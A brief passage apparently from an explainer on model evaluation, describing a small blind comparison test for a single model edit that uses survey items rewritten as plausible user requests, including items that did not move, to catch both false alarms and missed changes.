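A developer checking a single edit can run a much smaller test. They can rewrite the survey items that moved most, and a random selection of those that didn't, as requests a user might plausibly make. Both versions of the model then answer the requests, and someone compares the replies without knowing which version wrote them. Including items that didn't move is important because without them the test could catch the survey's false alarms but not the changes it missed.
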